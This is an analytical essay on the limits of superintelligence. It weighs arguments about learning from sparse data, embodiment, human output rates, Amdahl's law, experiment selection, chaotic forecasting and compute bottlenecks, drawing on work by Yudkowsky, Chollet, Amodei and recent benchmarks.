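Yudkowsky thinks that people overlook nearly all the information in what they observe. His short story *That Alien Message* (2008) takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 on our scale. One day the stars start to flicker, one each second, and each flicker carries one bit. After about a month and a half, the roughly four million bits form a picture. Another picture follows about every ten years. Scientists study each one for a decade, work out that the pictures show objects in a universe with five dimensions of space, and find equations for how the objects move.

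Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. General relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity, in which mass bends space and time. Yudkowsky adds that a single frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

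Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to how much a mind can learn from each answer. If the answer to a question is yes with probability p, then a yes rules out possibilities with a total probability of 1 − p, and a no rules out those with a total probability of p. On average, the answer rules out 2p(1 − p), which is never more than half. An answer that is 90 per cent certain in advance rules out only 18 per cent on average. He argues that human scientists come nowhere near this limit. His ideal reasoner works much like Hutter's AIXI and would need infinite computing power.

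A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal replied that in Newton's theory all masses attract one another, but a webcam shows two falling apples moving side by side, not towards each other. For two 100-gram apples half a metre apart, the attraction is less than three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. In ten seconds the attraction would move each apple about a billionth of a metre. titotal's figure is roughly ten times smaller, apparently because of an arithmetic error, but no webcam could detect either distance. Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between two objects in the 1790s, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball and a specially built balance shielded from draughts.

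The frames also fit simpler explanations. The ground might pull equally on everything, or the camera might be inside an accelerating spaceship. Some of the evidence for Einstein's theory over Newton's came from centuries of observations of Mercury, whose orbit shifts by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts. At the end of the post, titotal reveals that the pictures of the apple and the grass were computer graphics. The programs that drew them contained neither theory of gravity, so nobody could have deduced the right theory from the pictures.

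Several readers defended Yudkowsky in the comments on *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple*. One argued that Einstein's theory may be about as simple as Newton's for a mind used to the mathematics of curved space. titotal granted this for someone who knew as much physics as Einstein, but three pictures don't contain that physics. Another reader cited Yudkowsky's estimate that the laws of physics take only about 500 bits to write down, far fewer than a photograph contains. However, most of the photograph's bits describe other things, such as the pattern on the apple's skin. A third reader pointed out that a complete hypothesis must also explain how the laws lead to this particular picture. This requires a description of the camera, the planet and the apple, which would be much longer than the laws.

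Yudkowsky and titotal are partly arguing about different claims. A mind that listed every simple set of equations would have general relativity on its list before it saw any apples. Yudkowsky's sentence is hard to refute if he means only that. titotal takes him to mean that the pictures would make the theory fairly probable, and the physics is a convincing answer to that claim. An engineer usually needs to know that a theory is probably true before using it. Clocks on navigation satellites run at a slightly different rate from clocks on the ground, and having the correct formula somewhere in a list of millions wouldn't help an engineer correct for the difference. Even the people in Yudkowsky's story don't rely on the pictures alone. They get onto the aliens' internet, read their physics papers and trick somebody into mixing chemicals for them.

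*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, by a pseudonymous computer scientist, argues that there is a second limit, because even when the data contain the answer, a mind has to find it step by step, and each step depends on what the mind already knows. A child can't learn to calculate powers before learning to multiply. When a mind seems to skip steps, it is reusing something it learned earlier, or something evolution or a designer built in. The computer scientist concludes that a superintelligence with no knowledge of the world is impossible, and that training an AI from nothing will always take a lot of data and time.

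Commenters replied with two difficult cases. The first was that human DNA contains less than a gigabyte of information, so evolution can't have built in much knowledge, yet toddlers learn from few examples. The computer scientist admitted this surprised him or her, but answered that DNA needs a complicated living system to turn it into a person. The second was AlphaZero, which taught itself to play Go and chess better than any human. It played a huge number of games to do so, which fits the claim that learning takes many steps, although a fast computer can get through them quickly.

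AlphaZero also had the complete rules of each game, so it could generate as much data as it needed without contact with the outside world. The chemist has no such rules for her catalyst. An AI model trained on every physics textbook doesn't need to observe falling objects to learn about gravity, but it still needs new data for questions nobody has answered, such as why this catalyst fails in this factory.

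### Whether intelligence needs a body

In *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), the cybernetics researcher Francis Heylighen argues that intelligence depends on rich, constant contact with the world through senses and muscles. For example, a child who misjudges the weight of a jug finds out immediately and adjusts her grip. Heylighen doubts that an AI shut inside a computer could improve itself into a superintelligence.

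Chalmers replies that if bodies and culture are essential to intelligence, engineers can provide them. They could give an AI a robot body and put it among other intelligent beings, or simulate a body and its surroundings, though the simulation would take more computing power. According to Chalmers, Heylighen also suggested that values need a rich environment, and that an AI without values would improve less and less until it levelled off. Chalmers answers that this is no problem for an AI that has such an environment. He allowed an extra century for the body and its surroundings in a rough timetable for copying a human brain in a computer.

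Language models have no bodies and learn mainly from material that people have written or recorded, yet some have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. That is surprising if all intelligence depends on senses and muscles. Heylighen might reply that the models learned second-hand from the experience of people who had bodies. Mathematics needs less contact with the world than most subjects, so these proofs are weak evidence about whether a mind without a body could run a chemistry laboratory.

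The simulated surroundings Chalmers suggests would limit what a mind could learn, because a simulation contains only what its programmers put into it and what follows from that. An AI can learn to walk in a simulation because programmers know the laws of motion. But if nobody has discovered that a trace of sulphur ruins a certain catalyst, and the program doesn't calculate chemical reactions from basic physics, a simulated chemist could work in a simulated laboratory for a thousand years without finding out.

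### Ten bits a second

Bodies also limit how quickly a mind can act. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second. They base this on how many different things a person could do in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task, such as how hard a typist hits the keys.

A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. Each character carries about one bit because English is predictable. After "th", the next letter is very often "e". The typist therefore produces about ten bits a second. Typists depend on the predictability of English and slow down sharply when they copy random letters. In an interview with The Transmitter, Meister explained the figure another way, saying that in the next second the typist could produce any of about 1,000 strings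 of letters, which is roughly 2¹⁰.

| Activity | Information and time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising random binary digits | 1,467 bits in 5 minutes | 5 |
| Typing English | About 1 bit for each of 10 characters a second | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 12 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 18 |
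| Speaking (17 languages) | Samples of under a minute | 39 |
| Recognising objects | Half a second | 30–50 |

The figures differ by a factor of ten, but all are tiny compared with what the senses take in. Each eye has about six million cones, the cells that detect colour, and each cone can transmit about 270 bits a second, so one eye's cones can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second in total. Zheng and Meister calculate that people take in roughly 100 million times as much information as they act on, and say nobody knows why.

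The main published objection is that the estimate leaves out most of what the body does. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026), Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argue that the limit seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement. Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) reports that Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates.

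Zheng and Meister considered one kind of unconscious processing, the way a young animal's visual system adapts to what it sees. Kittens that grew up surrounded by vertical stripes saw lines within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. Learning this narrower range takes only log₂(180/40), or about two bits. That is a reasonable answer about learning to see, but it doesn't cover the control of movement. A person walking over rocks has to keep adjusting dozens of muscles, and a small error in one can make her fall.

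*More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) notes that existing estimates come from people using their natural bodies and a fixed interface, such as a keyboard. Other equipment might give different figures. But Caltech's *Thinking Slowly* suggests that people would communicate through a brain implant at the same ten bits a second.

The rate at which somebody produces information is a poor measure of intelligence, because it shows how fast they can express their decisions but little about how good those decisions are. In a chess position with 32 possible moves, a beginner and a world champion both produce five bits by choosing one. A mathematician who spends ten years finding out whether a conjecture is true and then announces "yes" has produced about one bit.

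A low output rate would still be a serious nuisance for a very fast thinker. Suppose the chemist's brain runs a thousand times faster but she still speaks at normal speed. Dictating a 50,000-word report at 160 words a minute would take her a little over five hours, which would feel to her like about 217 days.

### Amdahl's law and waiting time

The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as the other parts allow. If thinking takes up a share p of a project and becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes

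1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. This is the general form of Thorstad's example, in which a program spent a tenth of its time on something that nobody could speed up.

Suppose the chemist's project takes 100 days, and she spends 60 of them thinking and 40 waiting for reactions. If her thinking became instantaneous, the project would still take 40 days, so it would go only 2.5 times as fast.

| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Instantaneous thinking |
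|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 times | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 91 times | 100 times |

At 60 per cent, most of the benefit comes from the first tenfold increase in speed. Beyond that, the chemist is much like Hutter's agent, with plenty of time to reflect but little new information.

The same increase in thinking speed should therefore help some subjects much more than others. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that formal and theoretical subjects will gain most from AI at first. In theoretical computer science, a program can check a proof written in the language Lean at little cost. In medicine, a trial that asks whether patients survive for five years takes at least five years, whoever designs it.

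But Amdahl's law treats the waiting time as fixed, and a good thinker may find ways to shorten it. AI can already help match patients to clinical trials, so that researchers spend less time finding volunteers. A medical researcher might find a blood test that predicts survival after six months, although somebody would have to follow patients for longer to confirm that it works. If the chemist works out how to solve her problem with half as many experiments, she waits 20 days instead of 40. With instantaneous thinking as well, her project would be five times faster.

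### Choosing better experiments

If the chemist tests her 10,000 possible causes one at a time, the first result will almost certainly be no, so it gives her only about 0.0015 bits of information on average. An experiment that could rule out half the causes would give her one bit, nearly 700 times as much. She might do this by changing many conditions together and seeing whether the catalyst survives. Better thinking can bring her up to at most one bit per yes-or-no result, so she still needs 14 results to find the cause. It also can't guarantee that a suitable experiment exists.

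*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments in AI research. It used eight open-ended tasks, such as selecting training text or training a language model. The model under test, called the "Researcher", could only describe experiments and interpret the results. A second AI, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each run could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single Nvidia H100 chip and had to finish within 120 hours. The Researcher's thinking time counted only towards the 120-hour limit.

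Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked under the same conditions and without AI help in designing experiments. The best human attempt at each task became the standard. A model that reached the same score in half the computing time was twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model was probably more efficient than the best experts, but the size of its lead is unclear. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

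The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. Newer models seem to be improving mainly by reaching good results with less experimenting.

Extra thinking apparently replaced some experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, keep thinking between experiments, it became about 1.4 times as efficient but cost 53 per cent more. It began writing down predictions before each experiment and deciding in advance when to give up. The confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain could be due to chance, but efficiency also rose across the model's lower settings as it thought more.

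A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to use earlier runs to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models' error was about halfway between the error from simply assuming that the next score would equal the last one and the smallest error anybody could achieve. No amount of intelligence would reduce the error to zero, because the same experiment gives slightly different results each time.

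Experiments are easier to choose in TasteVal than in most laboratories, because its tasks have a clear score and scoring usually takes less than ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, although four tasks are too few to be sure. Models were worse than the best experts at judging whether a small improvement was real, and one of the strongest models rarely repeated an experiment to check.

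The models produced no fundamentally new ideas either. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' solutions, and it found that every component already appeared in the published literature. It found the same for the human experts' solutions, so the tasks may not have required new ideas.

An experiment in *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (Cang, 2026) shows how a clever method of choosing experiments can go wrong. Two AI models had to find an equation for how a quantity changed with three inputs. As one input increased, the quantity fell smoothly except for a narrow peak covering 7 per cent of that input's range. The starting data missed the peak. Each model could then take two new measurements in each of twelve rounds.

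| Method of choosing measurements | Trials that measured inside the peak |
|---|---|
| Always measuring in the middle of the widest gap | 32 of 32 |
| Random choice | 82% expected |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19 of 32 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 1 of 32 |

GPT-6.1-Sol tended to measure where its best equations disagreed most, which is a standard and usually sensible strategy. But those equations all described smooth curves and agreed with one another across the gap that hid the peak, so the model used its measurements to test tiny differences between wrong equations. In a larger set of trials, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found the correct equation in all ten trials where it had measured three or more points inside the peak, so it could evidently use the right data once it had them.

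Cang designed the task to expose this weakness and didn't let the models run code, so the models might do better in normal use. The method that always found the peak also had an advantage, because it was given the input to search along. But the result fits the formula for how much an answer can rule out. GPT-6.1-Sol chose measurements that could distinguish one smooth curve from another, and it gave a peak such a low probability that looking for one seemed a waste of a measurement. A scientist who is too sure of her explanations can make the same mistake.

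### When ideas arrive faster than results

Choosing well among ideas matters more when AI makes them easy to produce. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes checking AI-generated ideas as a new bottleneck in science, which is what Amdahl's law predicts when only the thinking gets faster. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that scientific AI systems must choose which ideas get more computing even before any reach a laboratory. In one such system, Google's Co-Scientist, AI agents debate and rank biomedical hypotheses.

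Suppose the chemist can test two ideas a day and one idea in a hundred is right. She finds a right one every 50 days on average. If an AI gives her 20 more ideas a day of the same quality, they just add to her backlog, and she still finds a right one every 50 days. If the AI can also pick out the better ideas, so that one in ten of those she tests is right, she finds one every five days while still testing two a day.

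## Limits set by the environment

If the chemist can test only two ideas a day, even perfect judgement would give her at most two right ones a day. Improving from one right idea in ten to nine in ten would make her nine times as productive, but going from nine in ten to ten in ten would add only one right idea every five days. After that, she would need a second laboratory to go any faster, however much her mind improved.

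Some tasks have a best result that no mind can beat. The environment can also limit a mind because events are unpredictable, its rivals start from a better position, or it needs people and equipment that thinking can't replace.

### The best possible play

Hutter imagines a world that consists only of games of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). A player who follows the best strategy never loses, and many children learn it. He argues that nobody in this world could behave more intelligently than such a player, so a machine that ran a billion times faster would gain nothing from its speed.

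Chess has a best strategy too, which is to look ahead to the end of every possible game, but this would take any real computer too long. Programs can keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it. Hutter suggests that the universe may contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player.

Even in noughts and crosses, some players who never lose will win more often than others. If the first player starts in the centre, four of the opponent's eight possible replies lead to a draw and four lose. If the first player starts in a corner, only a reply in the centre avoids defeat. Both openings lead to a draw if neither side makes a mistake, but against somebody who chooses the first reply at random, a perfect player can win at least seven games in eight from the corner and only half from the centre. Even a player who knows the game completely can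 therefore benefit from understanding how people go wrong.

On Hutter's definition of intelligence, the real world also has a highest possible score, which AIXI would get. Hutter doubts that people are close to that score but says he can't rule it out. One reason he gives for taking the possibility seriously is that people have often called behaviour irrational and later found that it made sense for the goal behind it. If we were close, a machine with enormous computing power but senses and limbs like ours would be more intelligent than us without being incomprehensible to us.

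Chess is a reason to be cautious about assuming that people are near the limit set by the environment. People have studied the game for centuries, with books, professional players and prizes. The best human players now have ratings of about 2,850 and the best programs about 3,600, although the two scales are not quite the same. With a gap of 750 points, the human champion would expect to score about one point in 75 games against the best program. All that study brought people nowhere near the limit in chess, although they easily reach it in noughts and crosses.

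### Starting a piece down

A much better player can still lose from a bad enough position. Chess players have long evened games by having the stronger side start without a piece, and programs have played grandmasters and amateurs this way.

| What the program gave up | Players | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A pawn, a rook for a lesser piece, or several free moves | Komodo against Hikaru Nakamura, 2016 | Three draws and one win for Komodo |
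| A knight | Komodo against David Smerdon, 2020 | Smerdon won 5–1 |
| A knight | Leela Chess Zero, retrained for handicap games, against grandmasters in fast games | Leela has beaten several |
| The queen | Leela, retrained in the same way, against club players in fast games | Leela often wins |

Without a handicap, Komodo would have beaten either grandmaster in almost every game. Without its knight, it lost 5–1 to Smerdon, which corresponds to playing about 280 Elo points worse than he did, though six games are too few for an accurate figure.

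Leela did better than Komodo with the same handicap largely because its programmers trained it to allow for its opponent's mistakes. An ordinary program rates each move as if its opponent will always find the best reply. When it is a knight down, it rates every line of play as bad and gives little preference to lines that a person would find difficult. The retrained program avoids exchanging pieces and sets hard problems, as the corner opening does in noughts and crosses.

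How large a handicap skill can overcome therefore depends on how many mistakes the opponent makes, and no mind could win without its queen against an opponent that plays perfectly. A club player who loses a three-minute game to the program when it plays without its queen might beat it with an hour to think.

Suppose a rival company has ten laboratories, each testing two ideas a day, and one in ten of its ideas is right. It finds two right ideas a day. Our chemist, with one laboratory, can match it only if she is never wrong. If the company opens an eleventh laboratory, she will fall behind however well she chooses. But unlike a chess player, she could persuade an investor to pay for more laboratories, or work on a catalyst that the company has overlooked.

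### How far ahead anyone can predict the weather

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially. Suppose that the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, and better instruments make the starting errors ten times smaller. The errors then take about 3.3 doublings to reach their old size, because 2 to the power 3.3 is about 10, so the forecast stays useful for about 6.6 days longer. Making the starting errors a million times smaller would extend it by about 40 days.

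This calculation assumes that errors of every size grow at the same rate. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that very small errors may grow faster, starting in small-scale motions such as gusts and spreading to whole weather systems. If halving the starting error adds two days to the forecast, halving it again adds one day, and each further halving adds half as much as the last, the total gain can never exceed four days, however good the instruments are. Scientists call this the "real" butterfly effect, and many think it limits detailed forecasts to about two weeks.

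Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged that limit using GraphCast, an AI weather model. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran the model from the recorded state of the atmosphere, compared the forecast with the actual weather, and slightly changed the starting state to reduce the error, repeating the process many times. The changes were about as large as ordinary measurement errors, but they cut the forecast error at ten days by 86 per cent on average. When the researchers adjusted 61 of the starting states to fit a longer period, the forecasts stayed useful for about 27 days.

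Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method uses the weather it is meant to predict. The changes also seem to have corrected some of GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim put the same starting states into a different model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by only 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast.

GraphCast may also make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent AI weather models and found that they struggled to reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the training records, which leave out small, fast motions. It compared networks of the same design trained on a simplified set of weather equations. A network trained only on the large,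 slow variables did not reproduce the butterfly effect. One trained on all the variables showed something very like it, but predicted the large variables about seven times less accurately.

Pangu-Weather shows a similar pattern. It comes in versions that move the forecast forward by different lengths of time. The version that moves a day at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. In the version that moves an hour at a time, errors grew more realistically, but the forecasts were useful for only two days. Part of the reason may be that the hourly version takes 24 times as many steps, so its own mistakes have more chances to build up.

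Vonich and Hakim point out that their long forecasts matched the real weather, and suggest that small errors may have little effect on large weather systems. Hassanzadeh and colleagues give a convincing reason why AI models miss the butterfly effect, but this doesn't show how strong the effect is in the real atmosphere. The limit on forecasting large weather systems could be about two weeks or more than a month.

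A supposed limit may also apply only to one method. According to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, an earlier study estimated that forecasting the weather from past data alone would need about 10³⁰ years of records. The estimate was based on finding a past day almost identical to today and seeing what happened next. AI models trained on about forty years of records now beat the best physics-based models on many measures, because they learn how the weather changes and don't need a near-identical day.

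Chaos also limits prediction more than it limits achievement. A couple who can't predict whether it will rain on their wedding day can still hire a tent.

### Whether people are near the ceiling in forecasting

Elections and wars may be similarly unpredictable. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that few real tasks are like chess, where human limitations allow machines to far outperform people. In many other tasks, chance makes some errors unavoidable, and they think trained people already make almost as few errors as possible. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

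A simple calculation shows what such a ceiling would look like. One common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability it gives and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, the best possible forecast is 0.7, and its average squared error is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A forecaster who says 0.6 has an average squared error of 0.22. The second forecast is worse, but the scores are so close that it would take many questions to tell the two forecasters apart.

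However, the 70 per cent depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone who has seen a private poll may have good reason to say 90 per cent. A ceiling for everyone who has read the same newspapers might not apply to an AI that had also read every local newspaper and company report.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the best AI bots in six tournaments. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

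| Tournament | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the latest gap is far too small to show that the professionals were really better. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this result, but it favours their view only slightly, because we would see the same result if the bots had just caught up and were about to overtake the professionals. It will be much better evidence of a ceiling if the gap stays near zero for several years while AI models keep improving at other things.

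The scores for single forecasters suggest that most of them have not reached the limit of what is possible. In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. In the spring tournament, according to Metaculus, the top bot alone scored −4.5 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. If combining forecasts reduces the error, chance can't have caused all of it. This doesn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who were thinking especially of teams.

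AI systems did better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) reports that they took the top two places in September. No AI had won before. This is evidence against the idea that people can always keep level with machines, but it is weaker than it first appears because the machines were competing with individuals. The margin may also have been small. A leaderboard in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), from before the contest ended, shows a bot leading with 661 points and a person second with 621.

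De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. A ceiling in forecasting would be consistent with such a rapid change, because the bots started well below it.

ForecastBench, another test, compares AI with "superforecasters", people with exceptional records of prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* says that several systems are now statistically indistinguishable from them. But the institute last collected the human forecasts in 2024, so the comparison depends on an adjustment that becomes less reliable with time.

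Half of the ForecastBench questions come from sites where people bet on events or predict them, and forecasters see the current price or probability before they answer. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculated that 442 of 527 entries did worse than they would have by copying that number. After allowing for the number of tests, none was demonstrably better. This favours the view that there isn't much left to predict once a market has collected what people know. But the superforecasters had a lower average squared error than the market on 57 questions (0.083 against 0.100), and the best AI system also came close to a clear improvement. If those gains are real, forecasters can still do better than the market price.

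Alexander (2026) reports stronger claims in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. One company founder told him that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a betting site in seven months. Another said their AI was beating the stock market by 25 per cent. He believes them, and if they are right, forecasts can be much more accurate than market prices. But luck could also explain the first result, because $35 has to double only about sixteen times to reach $2 million. If 65,536 people each bet everything on sixteen fair coin tosses, on average one of them would win all sixteen, and the losers would be less likely to talk about their results.

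Alexander's later essay, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. He thinks it is unclear how well AI can answer conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. These are harder to score because only one election result happens.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky on what a better brain could do

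Chollet's 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* argues that a better brain would achieve little by itself. Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet holds that intelligence is situational, meaning that every mind is specialised for its own body and surroundings. He doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive for more than a few days. He also cites the "no free lunch" theorem about averages over all possible problems.

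Yudkowsky replies that this average includes worlds where the past can't be used to predict the future. In our world, some methods work in many more situations than others. For a coin that may be biased, a rule that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance is useful only for one kind of coin. A better rule, Laplace's, gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails, or about two-thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. It can estimate any bias, but it misses patterns that a person would notice, such as heads and tails taking turns. As for the octopus, Yudkowsky expects that people could learn to steer an octopus-shaped robot, since they have learned to drive cars and fly planes.

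This is a good answer to the claim that no mind is more general than another. But Laplace's rule may need about two hundred tosses to estimate a bias closely. If each toss were a twelve-hour experiment, the chemist would need more than three months.

**The environment limits what a mind can become.** Chollet says a clever child raised in the jungle would not achieve much, and that people with very high IQs don't have exceptional power over the world. He thinks our surroundings now limit us more than our brains do, and compares improving the brain alone to trying to raise a factory's output by speeding up the conveyor belt.

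Yudkowsky answers that human brains are all very similar. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other people's, so his life shows little about what a brain that large or fast could do. Even the cleverest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but people have walked on the Moon. He also mentions AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed all human knowledge of Go after three days of playing against itself.

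The comparison with chimpanzees is a strong argument against judging all minds by the range of human ability. AlphaGo Zero is weaker evidence about how much the environment limits a mind, because it could generate all the experience it needed. Yudkowsky accepts that a mind needs some experience of the world, but says Chollet hasn't shown that getting enough of it would slow the mind down much. Yudkowsky hasn't shown that a little experience is enough, either, and the amount needed surely differs between chemistry and Go.

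**People rely mostly on thinking that others have already done.** No single person could design an advanced AI from nothing. Billions of people built up the necessary science over thousands of years and stored much of it in books and machines. Chollet concludes that an AI will be no more able than a single person to design something better than itself.

In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) similarly distinguish an individual's intelligence from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems, for example with technology. Human intelligence hasn't changed much, so it can't explain most of the growth in what people can do.

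Yudkowsky objects that one system can sometimes do better than a whole civilisation, as AlphaGo Zero did at Go. The chess champion Garry Kasparov also once won a game against thousands of people, who discussed their moves online with the help of four strong players. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that people combine their thinking inefficiently because they can only talk to one another slowly.

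Evidence since 2017 has weakened Chollet's conclusion more than his premise. In Jaffe and Sherburn's trials, Claude Opus 5.5 chose AI experiments more efficiently than the best human experts, so AI can contribute far more to designing AI than one ordinary person can. But it still relied on civilisation for the papers it learned from and the chips it ran its experiments on.

Chollet adds that science has progressed at a steady rate despite gaining far more people and better tools, because bottlenecks always appear. Yudkowsky partly agrees about recent science, but blames badly run institutions. He points out that the world economy has grown exponentially, which it could not have done if every shortage had stopped it.

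### Amodei's limiting factors

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes these bottlenecks by asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little more intelligence would add when everything else stays the same. He borrows the idea from economics. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, won't gain much by hiring another pilot.

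Dario Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace" lists five things that could hold back a very intelligent AI. Cells and animals grow at their own speed. Data may be scarce, as in particle physics, which has many clever theories but too few experiments to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than we can. Laws, habits and fears can prevent people from using a technology that works. The laws of physics forbid some things, such as travelling faster than light.

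Amodei expects most of these factors, except the laws of physics, to matter less over time. An AI might find an experiment on cells in a dish that replaces a slower one on animals, or help design a faster way to run clinical trials. He predicts that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. That would be a tenfold speed-up, which is impossible by Amdahl's law if more than a tenth of the work is waiting that nobody can shorten.

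### Whether researchers can replace computers

AI research depends less on cells and clinical trials, but it needs a lot of computing power. Yudkowsky guessed in his reply to Chollet that progress would be about 50 times faster if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster, but at most 5 times faster if they instead had computers a thousand times faster. Tadepalli's formula for research progress gives a similar figure for faster thinking, about 45, but a much higher one for faster computers, about 22.

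Tadepalli's formula assumes that researchers can replace computers to a certain degree. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is zero, labour and computing are like pilots and planes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. The higher it is, the more easily one can replace the other. A common formula is

progress = (½Lᵖ + ½Cᵖ)^(1/p), where p = 1 − 1/σ.

- L is the amount of research labour and C is the amount of computing power, both set at 1 to begin with.
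- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. When it is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × C.

The table shows how much faster progress becomes when only the labour increases.

| Elasticity of substitution | Ten times more labour | A thousand times more labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No faster | No faster |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 2.6 | 4.6 times | About 330 times |

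The last two rows are fairly close for a tenfold increase in labour, but they differ by a factor of ten for a thousandfold increase, which AI researchers might provide. When the elasticity is below 1, speed has a maximum that no amount of extra labour can exceed.

The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In one version of their model, all computing power for research counts equally, and the elasticity is about 2.6. The elasticity is about zero in another version, which measures computing power by how many experiments a company can run at the scale of its largest models. Each such experiment now uses far more computing power because those models have grown enormously.

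The two estimates correspond to the top and bottom rows of the table. A thousand times more AI researchers could transform the field without new computers if they can learn what they need from small experiments, but the extra researchers would mostly be waiting for computers if new ideas have to be tested at full scale. Data from only four companies can't show which estimate is closer to the truth, especially since no company in that period had a thousand times more researchers than its computers could support.

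Neither estimate measures the effect of making researchers better rather than more numerous. Extra thinking may have replaced some experiments in Jaffe and Sherburn's trials. A company could test this on a larger scale by giving one team much better AI researchers but no extra computers, then comparing its progress with a similar team's.
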